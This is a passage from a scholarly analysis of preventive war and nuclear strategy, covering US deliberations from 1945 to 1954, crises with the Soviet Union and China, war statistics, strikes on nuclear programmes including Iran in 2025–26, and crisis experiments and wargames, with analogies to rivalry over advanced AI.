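In August 1950 the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, said publicly that the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, then recommended preventive war in an interview and lost his post. President Truman later wrote, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) shows that preventive war had support inside the armed forces before 1950. In 1947 a board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini wanted a broader definition of aggression, so that American forces could strike before an enemy did serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the services, agreed that Truman should consider the change.

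The philosopher Bertrand Russell is reputed to have urged a nuclear attack in these years. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, finds that Russell publicly proposed that the West threaten war unless the Soviet Union accepted international control of atomic energy. Until 1948 he thought the Soviets would probably accept, but in a private letter that May he wrote that he did not expect them to yield without war. Lackey, in *Reply to Perkins on "Conditional Preventive War"*, maintains that Russell did call for preventive war, and Russell told the BBC in 1959 that this was "entirely true" (The Spectator, 1996). An ultimatum differs from a surprise attack, but Russell admitted that anyone who issues one must be prepared to fight. In terms of the bargaining model, he wanted to use the monopoly to force a deal that would stop the balance from shifting.

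American officials began to consider preventive war seriously after the first Soviet atomic test in August 1949. *NSC 68*, a 1950 National Security Council report, listed war as one of four possible policies and rejected it. It argued that an atomic attack would be powerful but would not make the Soviet government surrender. Soviet armies could still overrun most of Europe and Asia, and the long war that followed would ruin the countries that the United States wanted to protect. The report also argued that a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive" for Americans and would make it hard to build a stable order afterwards. It made an exception if a Soviet attack was under way or imminent, so it ruled out preventive war but allowed preemption.

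Military studies supported their doubts about what the bombs could achieve. The United States had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948. In May 1949 a military committee estimated that attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry but might strengthen the public's will to fight. According to the historian David Holloway, the Joint Chiefs' next emergency war plan assumed that such an attack would not defeat the Soviet Union. In effect, the Soviet threat to Western Europe deterred the United States before Soviet bombs could.

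The American arsenal then grew quickly. The table sets figures that the United States later declassified beside the Soviet numbers that the National Security Council expected in 1950:

| Year | American bombs | Expected Soviet bombs | American bombs for each Soviet one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 300 | 10–20 | 15–30 |
| 1951 | 440 | 25–40 | 11–18 |
| 1952 | 840 | 45–90 | 9–19 |
| 1953 | 1,170 | 70–135 | 9–17 |
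| 1954 | 1,700 | 200 | 8.5 |

The American lead grew every year, but officials thought their position was getting worse, because 200 Soviet bombs could do far more damage than 20, however many the United States had. Marc Trachtenberg argues in *A Wasting Asset* (1988) that this belief shaped American policy. Washington avoided confrontation in 1950 and 1951, while its rearmament was just beginning, and took more risks once the new forces were ready. Trachtenberg also thinks the impulse towards preventive war was much stronger than many scholars have assumed. H-Diplo/ISSF reviewers discussed this claim at length.

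President Eisenhower's papers partly support Trachtenberg. In September 1953 Eisenhower wrote to the secretary of state that an endless and ruinous arms race might force the country to consider whether it had a duty to future generations to start a war at the most favourable moment. In May 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs raised the idea of provoking a war before the Soviet Union had many hydrogen bombs. But in the summer of 1953 Eisenhower had noted that global war in defence of freedom was almost a contradiction in terms, and he never chose preventive war.

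By December 1954 the National Security Council (1954) had a draft policy, NSC 5440, on the growth of Soviet nuclear forces. It stated that only an agreement or a large-scale attack could stop this growth, and that an attack was unacceptable to the United States and its main allies. NSC 5440 projected that the Soviet Union would be able to cripple the United States within about five years, and that mutual deterrence might follow if the United States protected its ability to retaliate. Some drafters also wanted the United States to disavow preventive war publicly, because Soviet leaders who expected an attack might start a war themselves, the reciprocal fear that Schelling described several years later.

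The small size of the American arsenal best explains the country's restraint before 1950. It is a poor explanation for 1953 and 1954, when the United States had more than a thousand bombs, but by then a war would have exposed its allies to devastation and its own cities to serious damage. The United States had plenty of bombs and little to fear at home for only a few years, and it was fighting in Korea for most of them. The harm expected from a war therefore explains more of the restraint than the size of the arsenal does. The moral objection appears often in the records, but nearly always beside a practical one, so it is hard to tell whether it would have been enough alone.

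### A smaller first strike

In the summer of 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, threatened Western access to West Berlin. American intelligence was discovering that the Soviet Union had very few intercontinental missiles, with perhaps 20 launch pads, so the American lead was larger than Washington had thought. But the existing American war plan was an all-out attack that included China even if China stayed out of the war. It would have killed an estimated 108 million people in the Soviet Union and 104 million in China, according to the National Security Archive's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011).

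Carl Kaysen, a member of the White House staff, proposed a smaller surprise attack on Soviet nuclear forces for use if the Berlin crisis turned violent. According to Burr (2001), in *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration*, Kaysen hoped that sparing Soviet cities would give Soviet leaders a reason to spare American ones. President Kennedy asked his generals whether such a strike was feasible and how fast the Soviets could launch. The generals told him that Soviet crews on alert with fuelled missiles needed five to ten minutes, while crews on routine standby might need three hours. The plan would therefore have worked best against an unsuspecting enemy, but a violent crisis would probably have put Soviet crews on alert.

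General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had little interest in flexible plans. He said American forces could not fight slowly and selectively because too many of them would not survive an attack. The United States felt pressure to use its weapons early even though it was far ahead. On 17 October Khrushchev dropped his deadline, and four days later Kennedy's deputy defence secretary gave a speech advertising American superiority. Kennedy used the lead to bargain and never ordered the attack.

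The American Prospect's *U.S. Military Plan Nuclear First Strike 1963* (1994) makes the stronger claim that the military briefed Kennedy that July on a plan to attack the Soviet Union in late 1963. The evidence is ambiguous, because the committee that gave the briefing normally estimated what a Soviet attack would do to the United States, and the surprise attack it described may have been a Soviet one.

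### Whether to bomb China's programme

Kennedy thought that a Chinese bomb might be the worst event of the 1960s. China was nowhere near parity with the United States, so an attack would have been preventive in a different sense, stopping a weak rival from acquiring any deterrent. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) quotes an official who remembered Kennedy wondering aloud whether "an anonymous airplane" could destroy the few Chinese facilities. *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (National Security Archive, 2014) reports that Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, mentioned an "accidental drop" on them in a June 1963 diary entry. Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later dismissed all this as talk. But officials drew up contingency plans for air attacks and discussed with Taiwan's intelligence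 chief how to delay the Chinese programme.

*The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) includes many documents from the debate over these plans. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs listed options ranging from diplomatic pressure to nuclear attack, and warned that none was sure to work. They preferred to act jointly with the Soviet Union, but Soviet leaders showed no interest.

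Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued against attacking China's nuclear facilities. He reasoned that a few bombs would help China deter an attack on its own territory but would not enable it to destroy the United States, which could still destroy China. He also thought that a strike might miss some facilities, that China could rebuild the rest, and that the political damage would last for years. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) credits his analysis with a large part in the US decision not to strike.

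On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson, who was in the middle of an election campaign, and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack on China's nuclear plants by the United States alone. China tested its first bomb a month later, sooner than the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had predicted. American analysts had expected the bomb to contain plutonium, but it contained enriched uranium, so a strike based on their estimates might have concentrated on the wrong plants.

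In Debs and Monteiro's model, doubt about whether a programme exists can provoke an attack. But American officials already knew that China had a nuclear programme. They did not know where all of its facilities were or how far it had got, and this made an attack look less useful.

### The Soviet threat to China

China soon faced a similar threat from its former ally. In March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on a disputed island in the Ussuri River, and the fighting later spread to other parts of the border. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to a Soviet strike on China's nuclear facilities. China had tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967, but it had few weapons and no missile that could reach Moscow.

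If the Soviet Union meant to disarm China, waiting would make it harder. But an attack might have left a few Chinese weapons intact and started a long war against an enormous army. The American response was also discouraging, since President Nixon told his advisers that the United States could not let China be crushed. The Soviet prime minister met his Chinese counterpart at Beijing airport in September, and border talks began in October.

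Historians still disagree about whether the Soviet threat was serious or was meant to make China negotiate. If it was a bluff, it worked in the short run but backfired later. Chinese leaders remained so afraid of a Soviet attack that they sought better relations with the United States, and Nixon visited Beijing in 1972. Germany's naval challenge had pushed Britain towards France and Russia in much the same way.

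### Parity in what?

By the late 1950s the National Security Council was writing of "relative nuclear parity", meaning that each side could do the other intolerable harm, although the United States had several times as many weapons as the Soviet Union. Parity in the number of missiles came a decade later. In 1967 the United States stopped at 1,054 land-based intercontinental missiles and 656 on submarines, and the Soviet Union overtook it in land-based missiles around 1970.

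American leaders accepted this with much less alarm than the smaller Soviet arsenal had caused in the early 1950s. The numerical lead they were giving up was no longer much use. Robert McNamara, defence secretary until 1968, thought that more missiles would not protect American cities, because the Soviet Union could always add enough to destroy them.

In May 1972 the two countries signed the first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country two missile defence sites with 100 interceptors at each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. Neither country could then hope to shield its population from retaliation. An interim agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years. It allowed the Soviet Union about 2,350 and the United States about 1,710, but the United States had more bombers and warheads.

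Satellites could be used to count launchers but not the warheads each missile carried, and the agreement did not limit warheads. The United States began deploying missiles with several independently aimed warheads in 1970, and the Soviet Union followed a few years later. This again gave the attacker a numerical advantage, because one missile could destroy several enemy missiles in their silos.

### The window of vulnerability

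By the late 1970s some American strategists feared that the Soviet Union would soon have such a window. It was deploying 308 very large missiles that could each carry up to ten warheads, enough to aim nearly three at each of the 1,054 American silos. Paul Nitze, who had led the drafting of NSC-68, argued that a president who had lost most of the silos would have only bad choices. The missiles on submarines were too inaccurate to destroy what remained of the Soviet force, and using them against cities would invite the destruction of American ones. Nitze worried less that the Soviet Union would attack than that it would grow bolder because it knew it could win such an exchange.

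Soviet leaders never attempted a first strike on American missile silos. They would have had to launch thousands of warheads with near-perfect timing, trust that the Americans would not fire while the missiles were in the air, and hope that a president with thousands of warheads at sea would give in. In 1983, a commission led by the retired general Brent Scowcroft pointed out that silos, bombers and submarines protected one another, since an attacker could not easily destroy them all at once. Pavel Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) used Soviet records to show that Soviet missiles were also less accurate than American intelligence had thought. The apparent window of vulnerability came largely from mistaken estimates and from counting only one part of the American arsenal.

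The fear still led the United States to build more accurate missiles, which gave Soviet planners the same worry about their own silos. *In Search of Superiority* (Njolstad, 1994) describes American nuclear policy throughout the Cold War as a continuous search for superiority. Even at parity, neither government was convinced that the other had stopped trying to escape it.

### Able Archer

In November 1983, NATO officers rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. The United States was about to deploy missiles in West Germany that could reach the western Soviet Union in minutes, and Soviet leaders feared that such missiles could kill them before they ordered retaliation. Soviet spies had been looking for signs of a surprise attack since 1981. During the exercise, Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on alert, and some apparently loaded nuclear bombs.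 Leonard Perroots, an American air force general in Germany, noticed unusual activity and decided not to raise his own forces' alert level.

How close this came to war is disputed. The American president's intelligence advisory board concluded in 1990 that the United States might have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger" without knowing it. An American intelligence estimate of May 1984 had concluded that Soviet leaders did not believe they faced a real danger of attack. The historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), also finds little sign that top Soviet leaders thought the exercise was cover for an attack.

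The evidence that Soviet aircraft went on alert is stronger than the evidence about what Soviet leaders believed, and an alert can be a precaution. Even so, the episode resembles Schelling's case of nervous players with imperfect warnings. Both sides had forces that would survive a first strike, yet the Soviet Union prepared some of its weapons because of an exercise. If Perroots had responded with an alert, Soviet commanders might have taken it as confirmation that an attack was coming.

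### Three readings of the long peace

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that nuclear weapons kept the peace because even a small chance of retaliation by a few surviving bombs deters any sane government. Jervis agreed that mutual vulnerability made superiority nearly meaningless. Their account fits the years of parity well, including the fact that no one exploited the window of vulnerability. It explains less well why the Soviet Union escaped attack during the American monopoly, when it had no bombs.

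Matthew Kroenig disagrees about superiority. In a 2013 study of 20 crises between nuclear powers, he found that the side with more weapons was more likely to get its way. The Berlin crisis of 1961 is consistent with this, since Khrushchev backed down when he had far fewer weapons, although he did succeed in walling off East Berlin. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press doubt that vulnerability was ever as certain as Waltz supposed. They argued in 2006 that the United States might by then be able to destroy all of Russia's long-range nuclear weapons in a surprise attack. Even if this ability was real, it would have been very hard to rely on, because one surviving submarine could destroy several cities.

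Scott Sagan and others give more of the credit to luck. Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) describes accidents and false warnings that strict procedures were supposed to prevent. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, for example, an American base test-launched an intercontinental missile while other missiles there were armed for war. By contrast, the Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* says there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since that crisis.

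The absence of nuclear war does not prove that the system was safe. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent in each of the 44 years from 1946 to 1989, the world would have had a 64 per cent chance of avoiding it. At 3 per cent a year, the world would still have had a 26 per cent chance. Gavin (2019), in *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy*, treats nuclear history as the history of something that never happened, and warns that good historians hesitate to draw general lessons from it.

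The records reveal more about what governments considered than about how likely war was. Officials discussed preventive attacks mainly when one side was far ahead and expected its lead to shrink, as was true of the United States before 1955 and of both superpowers in their dealings with China. Once the two superpowers reached parity, the main fears were of error, surprise and a new weapon that would end the stalemate. The danger of a planned attack was therefore greater on the way to parity than after it, while accidents remained possible throughout.

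But the transition to parity was unusually easy for the leader. It took about 20 years, the United States could keep building weapons in the meantime, and it expected to still be able to retaliate at the end. Losing the lead made the United States somewhat less safe, but its leaders did not expect to be subjugated. NSC 5440 described a greater danger, that a technological breakthrough would convince one side it could destroy the other without effective retaliation, but neither superpower ever believed it had made such a breakthrough.

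## Statistics on wars and on strikes against weapons programmes

Political scientists have tried counting wars to get beyond single crises such as July 1914. Many start from the Correlates of War project's lists, which go back to 1816 and count a conflict between states as a war if at least 1,000 soldiers die in battle. The lists record who fought whom, but researchers have to judge motives themselves, and much of their disagreement comes from those judgements.

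### Preemptive wars

In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), Dan Reiter examined the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 and found three that began mainly because the attacker feared an imminent attack: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967. Only Israel's attack came close to having that fear as its sole motive. German leaders in 1914 also feared that Russia would grow stronger, and China wanted to keep American forces away from its border whether or not they were about to cross it.

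Reiter thinks preemption is so rare partly because striking first damages a country politically. On the morning of 6 October 1973, Israel's leaders knew Egypt and Syria would attack that day, and the army's chief of staff wanted to strike first. Prime Minister Golda Meir refused because she feared the United States would not help a country that seemed to have started the war.

Three of the 67 wars began because a government feared an imminent attack, but that share does not show how likely a frightened government is to strike. If governments had felt this fear only six times, three strikes would make it extremely dangerous, whereas if they had felt it 300 times, it would rarely have led to war. Nobody has a full list of the times a government feared an attack and waited, as China did in 1969.

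### Preventive wars

Dan Lindley's *Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars* counts the two kinds of war together and finds a much larger share. Its best estimate is 29 per cent of the 79 major wars between states since Napoleon, or about 23 wars, with a range of 19 to 33 per cent depending on the coding rules. The share was 15 to 18 per cent up to 1900 and 30 to 39 per cent after 1945. These figures are compatible with Reiter's if most of the 23 wars were preventive.

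A list of wars cannot show whether the preventive motive makes war more likely, because states may have the same motive in peacetime. If one side was losing ground before 30 per cent of wars, but also in 30 per cent of peaceful years, the motive would not help to predict war. Lemke (2003), in *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War*, defined the motive in measurable terms and found that it was often present when wars began but had no consistent effect on the probability of war.

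Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, used a different measure and reached the opposite conclusion. They argued that a proper test must account for the power leaders expect states to have in future, and that observed power shows only what states have now. They therefore built a statistical model to forecast each state's chance of winning a future war. When a state's forecast chance rose, the other state in the pair became more likely to start a war against it.

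Data on observed power can mislead because a successful preventive war stops the shift in power that prompted it. If a state attacks a rival that it expects to double in strength, and wins, the later figures will show no doubling. Bell and Johnson's forecasts avoid this problem, but they may differ from what leaders believed at the time. In the late 1970s, for example, some American strategists feared a window of vulnerability that accurate data would not have shown. The preventive motive probably raises the risk of war somewhat, since an effect appears when researchers use forecasts, which are closer to the theory, but the result clearly depends on how they measure expectations.

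The kind of shift may also matter. In the model in *Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022), unlikely but extreme shifts in power are the most dangerous, whereas in the simple bargaining example a one in ten chance of losing 50 percentage points is exactly as dangerous as a certain loss of five. The paper's statistical evidence, from an extension of Lemke's study of major powers, concerns a different prediction, that war becomes more likely when governments pay higher interest on their debts. The claim about extreme shifts is still theory, and it would be hard to test because large and rapid economic shifts are "exceedingly rare", as Monteiro and Debs (2018) note in *An Economic Theory of War*.

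### Equal power and the Thucydides Trap

Organski and Kugler tested their power-transition theory on pairs of the strongest states since the mid-nineteenth century, using periods of about 20 years, which gave them 20 cases. War broke out in five of the ten cases where one state was overtaking the other, but in none of the four where the states were unequal or the six where they were equal and neither was overtaking the other. This supports the idea that a change in ranking is more dangerous than equality itself. But with only ten cases of overtaking, the true risk of war could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 75 per cent. The cases are also not independent, since one world war can count as a war between several pairs.

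Stuart Bremer's *Dangerous Dyads* (1992) used far more data, about 200,000 pair-years from 1816 to 1965, where a pair-year is one pair of states observed for one year. War was less likely when one state was overwhelmingly stronger, but this mattered less than several other conditions, including whether the two states shared a border and whether they were allies. The result is also weaker evidence that parity is dangerous than it may seem. The pairs without an overwhelmingly stronger state include those in which one state was twice as strong as the other, so the result would hold even if exact equality carried no special risk.

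The best-known count is in Graham Allison's *Destined for War* (2017), which lists 16 cases in the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. Twelve of them ended in war. Allison calls the danger of war in such cases the *Thucydides Trap*, after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on the growth of Athens and the fear this caused in Sparta. The four peaceful cases are Spain's rise against Portugal in the late fifteenth century, the American rise against Britain, the Cold War, and Germany's rise in Europe since 1990.

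Critics such as Steve Chan, in *Thucydides's Trap?* (2020), object to how Allison chose and defined the cases. Allison counts Japan as a rising challenger to the United States in 1941, although its economy was less than a quarter the size of the American one. For 1914, his case is a rising Germany against Britain, but the German leaders who risked war that July were more afraid of Russia's rise. Allison tried to include every case, but there is no agreed rule for what counts as one, and adding eight peaceful cases would lower the share that ended in war from 75 to 50 per cent.

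Allison's count also lacks a comparison group. Europe's great powers were at war with one another in most years of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, so many pairs would have fought within a few decades whether or not either was rising. Even if the 16 cases were a random sample, they would be consistent with a true rate of war from about 50 to 90 per cent. Both cases that began after 1945 ended without war, which might be due to nuclear weapons or to chance.

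### Pairs of nuclear states

Rauchhaus's finding that nuclear powers rarely fight each other came from data on pairs of states from 1885 to 2000. In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (2015), Bell and Miller observed that earlier work of this kind implied that the risk of war between two nuclear powers was lower by a factor of some 2.7 million, which is hard to believe. An ordinary regression can produce such extreme figures when a group contains no wars, because nothing keeps the estimated risk from shrinking toward zero. The reduction was no longer statistically significant when Bell and Miller used methods better suited to rare events.

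There is little data on war between nuclear powers. Nine states had nuclear weapons at some point before 2001, which gives roughly 750 pair-years in which both states had them, depending on when Israel, India and Pakistan count as nuclear powers. In Bremer's data, about 0.4 wars broke out per 1,000 pair-years. At that rate, nuclear pairs would be expected to fight about 0.3 wars, so seeing none is not surprising.

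Many of these pairs were bitter rivals, however, and might have fought ten times as often as an average pair. At that rate, they would have been expected to fight about three wars. The chance of seeing none would be about 4 per cent, so the absence of war would be fairly good evidence that nuclear weapons had helped. But if Kargil counts as a war, the relevant chance is that of seeing one war or none, which is about 18 per cent. Whether Kargil passes the threshold of 1,000 deaths depends on disputed figures for Pakistani losses. Bell and Miller's result therefore does not show that nuclear weapons fail to deter war. There have been too few nuclear pairs to settle the question statistically.

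Bell and Miller also found that pairs with only one nuclear state have more small conflicts than other pairs, but not more wars. They think states pursue wider interests once they have nuclear weapons and so get into disputes with new opponents.

### When states attack nuclear programmes

Strikes on weapons programmes resemble an attack on an AI project more closely than most wars do, because in both cases the attacker wants to stop a rival from acquiring a capability. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every known case from 1941 to 2000 of a state attacking, or seriously considering attacking, another's nuclear facilities, and tested which conditions made this more likely. The perceived threat mattered most. States were more likely to attack or consider attacking if they had fought the target before, or if the target was highly authoritarian.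 Fuhrmann and Kreps found no sign that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deterred attackers.

The study behind that last finding covers only targets without nuclear weapons, so it shows that states will risk conventional retaliation to stop a programme, but not whether they would risk nuclear retaliation. Individual cases also suggest that fear of the consequences can restrain some governments, even if the effect doesn't show up in a statistical average. According to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, the United States refrained from bombing North Korea in 1994 partly because of the likely military consequences. India gave up plans to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s partly because it feared condemnation.

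The data have other weaknesses. Researchers can count only the plans they know about, so governments that kept secrets better will look more restrained than they were. Most of the strikes also took place during wars that had started for other reasons. Iraq and Iran bombed each other's reactors during their war in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi facilities in 1991 as part of the war over Kuwait.

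Of the pairs in this record, India and Pakistan come closest to being near-peers. In 1984 Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Kahuta and then called it off at the last minute, while Pakistani officials considered attacking Indian installations. Fuhrmann thinks an Indian strike would quite possibly have led to war. In 1988 the two countries agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and since 1992 they have exchanged lists of these installations every January.

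### What the strikes delayed

| Attack | What it damaged | Estimated delay | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, Iraq, 1981 | A reactor not yet in use | Disputed, perhaps none | Iraq started a larger secret programme |
| Al Kibar, Syria, 2007 | A reactor not yet in use | Apparently permanent | Syria bulldozed the site and built no known replacement |
| Stuxnet, Iran, 2009–10 | About 1,000 centrifuges | From very little to two years | Iran replaced the machines and added more |
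| Iran, June 2025 | Three enrichment plants | From a few months to two years | Inspectors lost access, and a larger war began in 2026 |

Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, but it is unclear whether this delayed an Iraqi bomb. France had supplied the reactor, and international inspectors monitored it, so Iraq would have struggled to use it for weapons in secret. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq had been only drifting towards a weapon, and that the attack persuaded Saddam Hussein to fund a determined secret effort to enrich uranium. In 1991, American bombers missed some Iraqi nuclear facilities because the United States did not know they existed.

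The attack on Syria was more successful because the programme depended on a single reactor. Syria had relied on North Korean help to build it, so could not easily replace it. Syria did not retaliate, and few governments condemned Israel. President George W. Bush had declined an Israeli request to bomb the site. He thought the mission would be easy but expected a severe political reaction to an attack without warning or public justification.

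Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant spin at damaging speeds while their operators saw normal readings. In 2012 the journalist David Sanger reported that American officials thought it and related efforts had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Sceptics pointed out that Iran's output of enriched uranium soon recovered. Sabotage can thus damage a well-guarded project without starting a war, but a target with spare parts and trained staff can repair the damage.

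### Iran in 2025 and 2026

On 12 June 2025 Iran told the UN's nuclear inspectorate, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning, and the United States soon joined in. *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. The attackers argued that Iran was getting too close to a bomb, while the IAEA had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that the strikes had set Iran's nuclear programme back by a few months. In July the Pentagon's spokesman said the delay was probably closer to two years.

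The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent when the bombing began. With further processing, that could be enough for up to ten bombs. Before the attack, inspectors had access to all of Iran's declared sites. Since then, Iran has not let them return to any of the bombed sites, so they cannot account for the uranium.

The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, saying they aimed to prevent an Iranian bomb, and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. After three months of war, the IAEA had made no major changes to its assessment of the nuclear programme, according to Reuters' *First IAEA report on Iran's nuclear programme since February shows little change* (2026). The two sides signed a memorandum in June meant to end the war, but ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) described talks as stalled in early December, with strikes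 and an American naval blockade continuing. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, accused the Americans of undermining negotiations by bombing.

In November the IAEA still did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material, as Reuters reported in *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The strikes destroyed much of Iran's ability to enrich uranium, and no Iranian bomb has appeared. But the attackers now know less about what remains, and in Debs and Monteiro's model, this kind of uncertainty leads states to attack on suspicion. The attackers decided to fight a much larger war within eight months of the June 2025 campaign.

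None of the three countries in the table had nuclear weapons at the time. These cases are therefore poor precedents for a strike on a data centre in China or the United States, since both countries could answer with nuclear weapons. The nearest case in Fuhrmann's record to an attack on a nuclear-armed state is from 1991, when Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor and missed by a wide margin. But nuclear weapons do not protect a state's forces from every attack. On 1 June 2025, in the fourth year of a war that Russia had started, Ukrainian drones damaged Russian long-range bombers that can carry nuclear weapons.

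### The wars that deterrence prevented

Counts of wars miss the cases in which deterrence worked. Suppose that 100 states could each start a programme that would shift the balance of power. In 90 cases the threat of a preventive attack is convincing, so the state never starts. The other ten states build in secret, and their rivals attack three of them. The threat of preventive war would have decided what happened in 90 of the 100 cases, but a researcher who saw only three attacks on record might conclude that preventive war hardly matters.

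The attacks that do occur are also a misleading sample. According to *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War*, the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely they are to hit states that were not arming. The prospect of an effective attack deters most real programmes, but it makes the attacker willing to act on weaker evidence. In the earlier bargaining example, the leader attacked once it put the chance of a hidden programme above 22 per cent. If attacking caused it no losses, that threshold would fall to about 17 per cent.

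States choose whether to build nuclear weapons, which biases comparisons of war rates between states with and without them in both directions. States that expect to fight have the most reason to build the weapons, so nuclear powers may look warlike for reasons that predate their arsenals. Some pairs of nuclear powers, such as Britain and France, would almost certainly be at peace without the weapons, so counting their years of peace as successes for deterrence exaggerates its effect.

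Counting only hostile pairs leaves even less evidence. The United States and the Soviet Union, the United States and China, the Soviet Union and China, and India and Pakistan have together spent roughly 165 pair-years as nuclear-armed rivals. None of these countries has tried to destroy its rival's nuclear forces. That record is consistent with zero risk, but also with a risk as high as 1.8 per cent a year for each pair, or about 17 per cent over a decade. It also contains no clear case in which one side was convinced that the other would soon be able to escape retaliation, which is what people who worry about superintelligence fear.

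## Laboratory experiments and simulated crises

Experimenters can stage a crisis that has never happened, change one condition and run it again. But their players risk at most a few dollars. The players have been volunteers competing for money, officials and experts in crisis exercises, and language models, the AI systems behind chatbots.

### Games played for money

In 2013 the psychologists Dora Simunovic, Nobuhiro Mifune and Toshio Yamagishi published an experiment using a game in which nobody can gain by attacking. Two strangers sit at separate computers, each with 1,500 yen and a button. If neither presses within a minute, both keep their money. If one presses, that player loses 100 yen, while the other loses 1,000 yen (about ten dollars at the time) and the chance to press back. The only selfish reason to press is fear that the other player is about to. A player who waits can expect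 1,500 yen minus 1,000 times the chance of being attacked, while one who presses first keeps 1,400, so pressing first pays more if the player thinks that chance is above 10 per cent.

About half of the players pressed the button when both had one, but hardly anyone did when only one player had it, so spite explains little of the aggression. A follow-up study in 2017 with 176 players found the same pattern, and it made no difference whether the opponent belonged to the player's own group or another.

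This game isolates Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack from almost everything else. The share of players who pressed is a poor guide to how governments would act, because it probably depends on the sums of money involved. If pressing cost 600 yen instead of 100, it would pay only if an attack was more than 60 per cent likely. But the game shows that many ordinary people will attack a stranger who has done nothing to them, merely because the stranger could attack first. Nir Halevy varied the risk of attack in a similar game and found that players struck more often when the risk was higher. Robert Böhm, Hannes Rusch and Özgür Gürerk (2016) studied groups, whose decisions are more like those of governments. Their players were more willing to harm another group when that group threatened their own.

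Other experiments test the effect of fearing decline. Dustin Tingley (2011) had players divide a resource repeatedly while their bargaining strength shifted. A longer future usually helps players in repeated games cooperate, but in Tingley's game it led to more wasteful conflict.

The earlier bargaining example suggests that this is because a declining state loses more by letting the balance shift when it cares more about the future. In that example, a benefit next year was worth nine tenths as much as one now, and the leader attacked. If it were worth only half as much, owning the prize forever would be worth 2 and attacking would be worth 0.7 × 2 - 1 = 0.4. The rival could then prevent the attack by giving up the prize for a single year.

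Kai Quek later used the laboratory to separate the two main obstacles to a bargain, private information and the inability to commit to a deal. Conflict became much more common when power was about to shift and the players could not bind themselves to a deal. Once power was shifting, private information made no significant difference, which supports Powell's emphasis on commitment problems. However, players in such experiments know the rules by which their strength will change, while governments competing in AI would have to guess how theirs will.

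### Exercises with officials and experts

Officials are harder to recruit than students, so few crisis games have enough runs to count as experiments. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, is an exception. It reports a randomised trial, run in early 2023, whose players had at least ten years of national security experience. The trial varied what players knew about how far a rival great power had built AI into its security apparatus. The rival's level of AI had no observable effect on their strategy. That is mildly reassuring, but the games did not test how players respond to a rival about to gain a decisive advantage, which is much more alarming than one that uses AI widely.

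The RAND Corporation has run exercises about AGI itself. Rich Girven of RAND counts 52 runs of nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a run, that is about 13 players each time. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes how each scenario combines an acute crisis for the United States with a step towards transformative AI. The players form a mock Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president on national security, and recommend a response.

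In their *Infinite Potential* report, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) summarise four runs of Robot Insurgency, a scenario in which the committee considers how to respond to a cyberattack. It tests how Americans handle an attack, not whether they would start one. Everyone in these exercises plays on the American side, which also limits what any of them can reveal about stability. If players recommended sabotaging a Chinese project, that would show that the option appealed to Americans, but the exercise would end without a Chinese team deciding how to retaliate.

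Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about AI and geopolitics, has teams on both the American and Chinese sides. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China to hold back its AI development. The moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the most advanced chip plants are.

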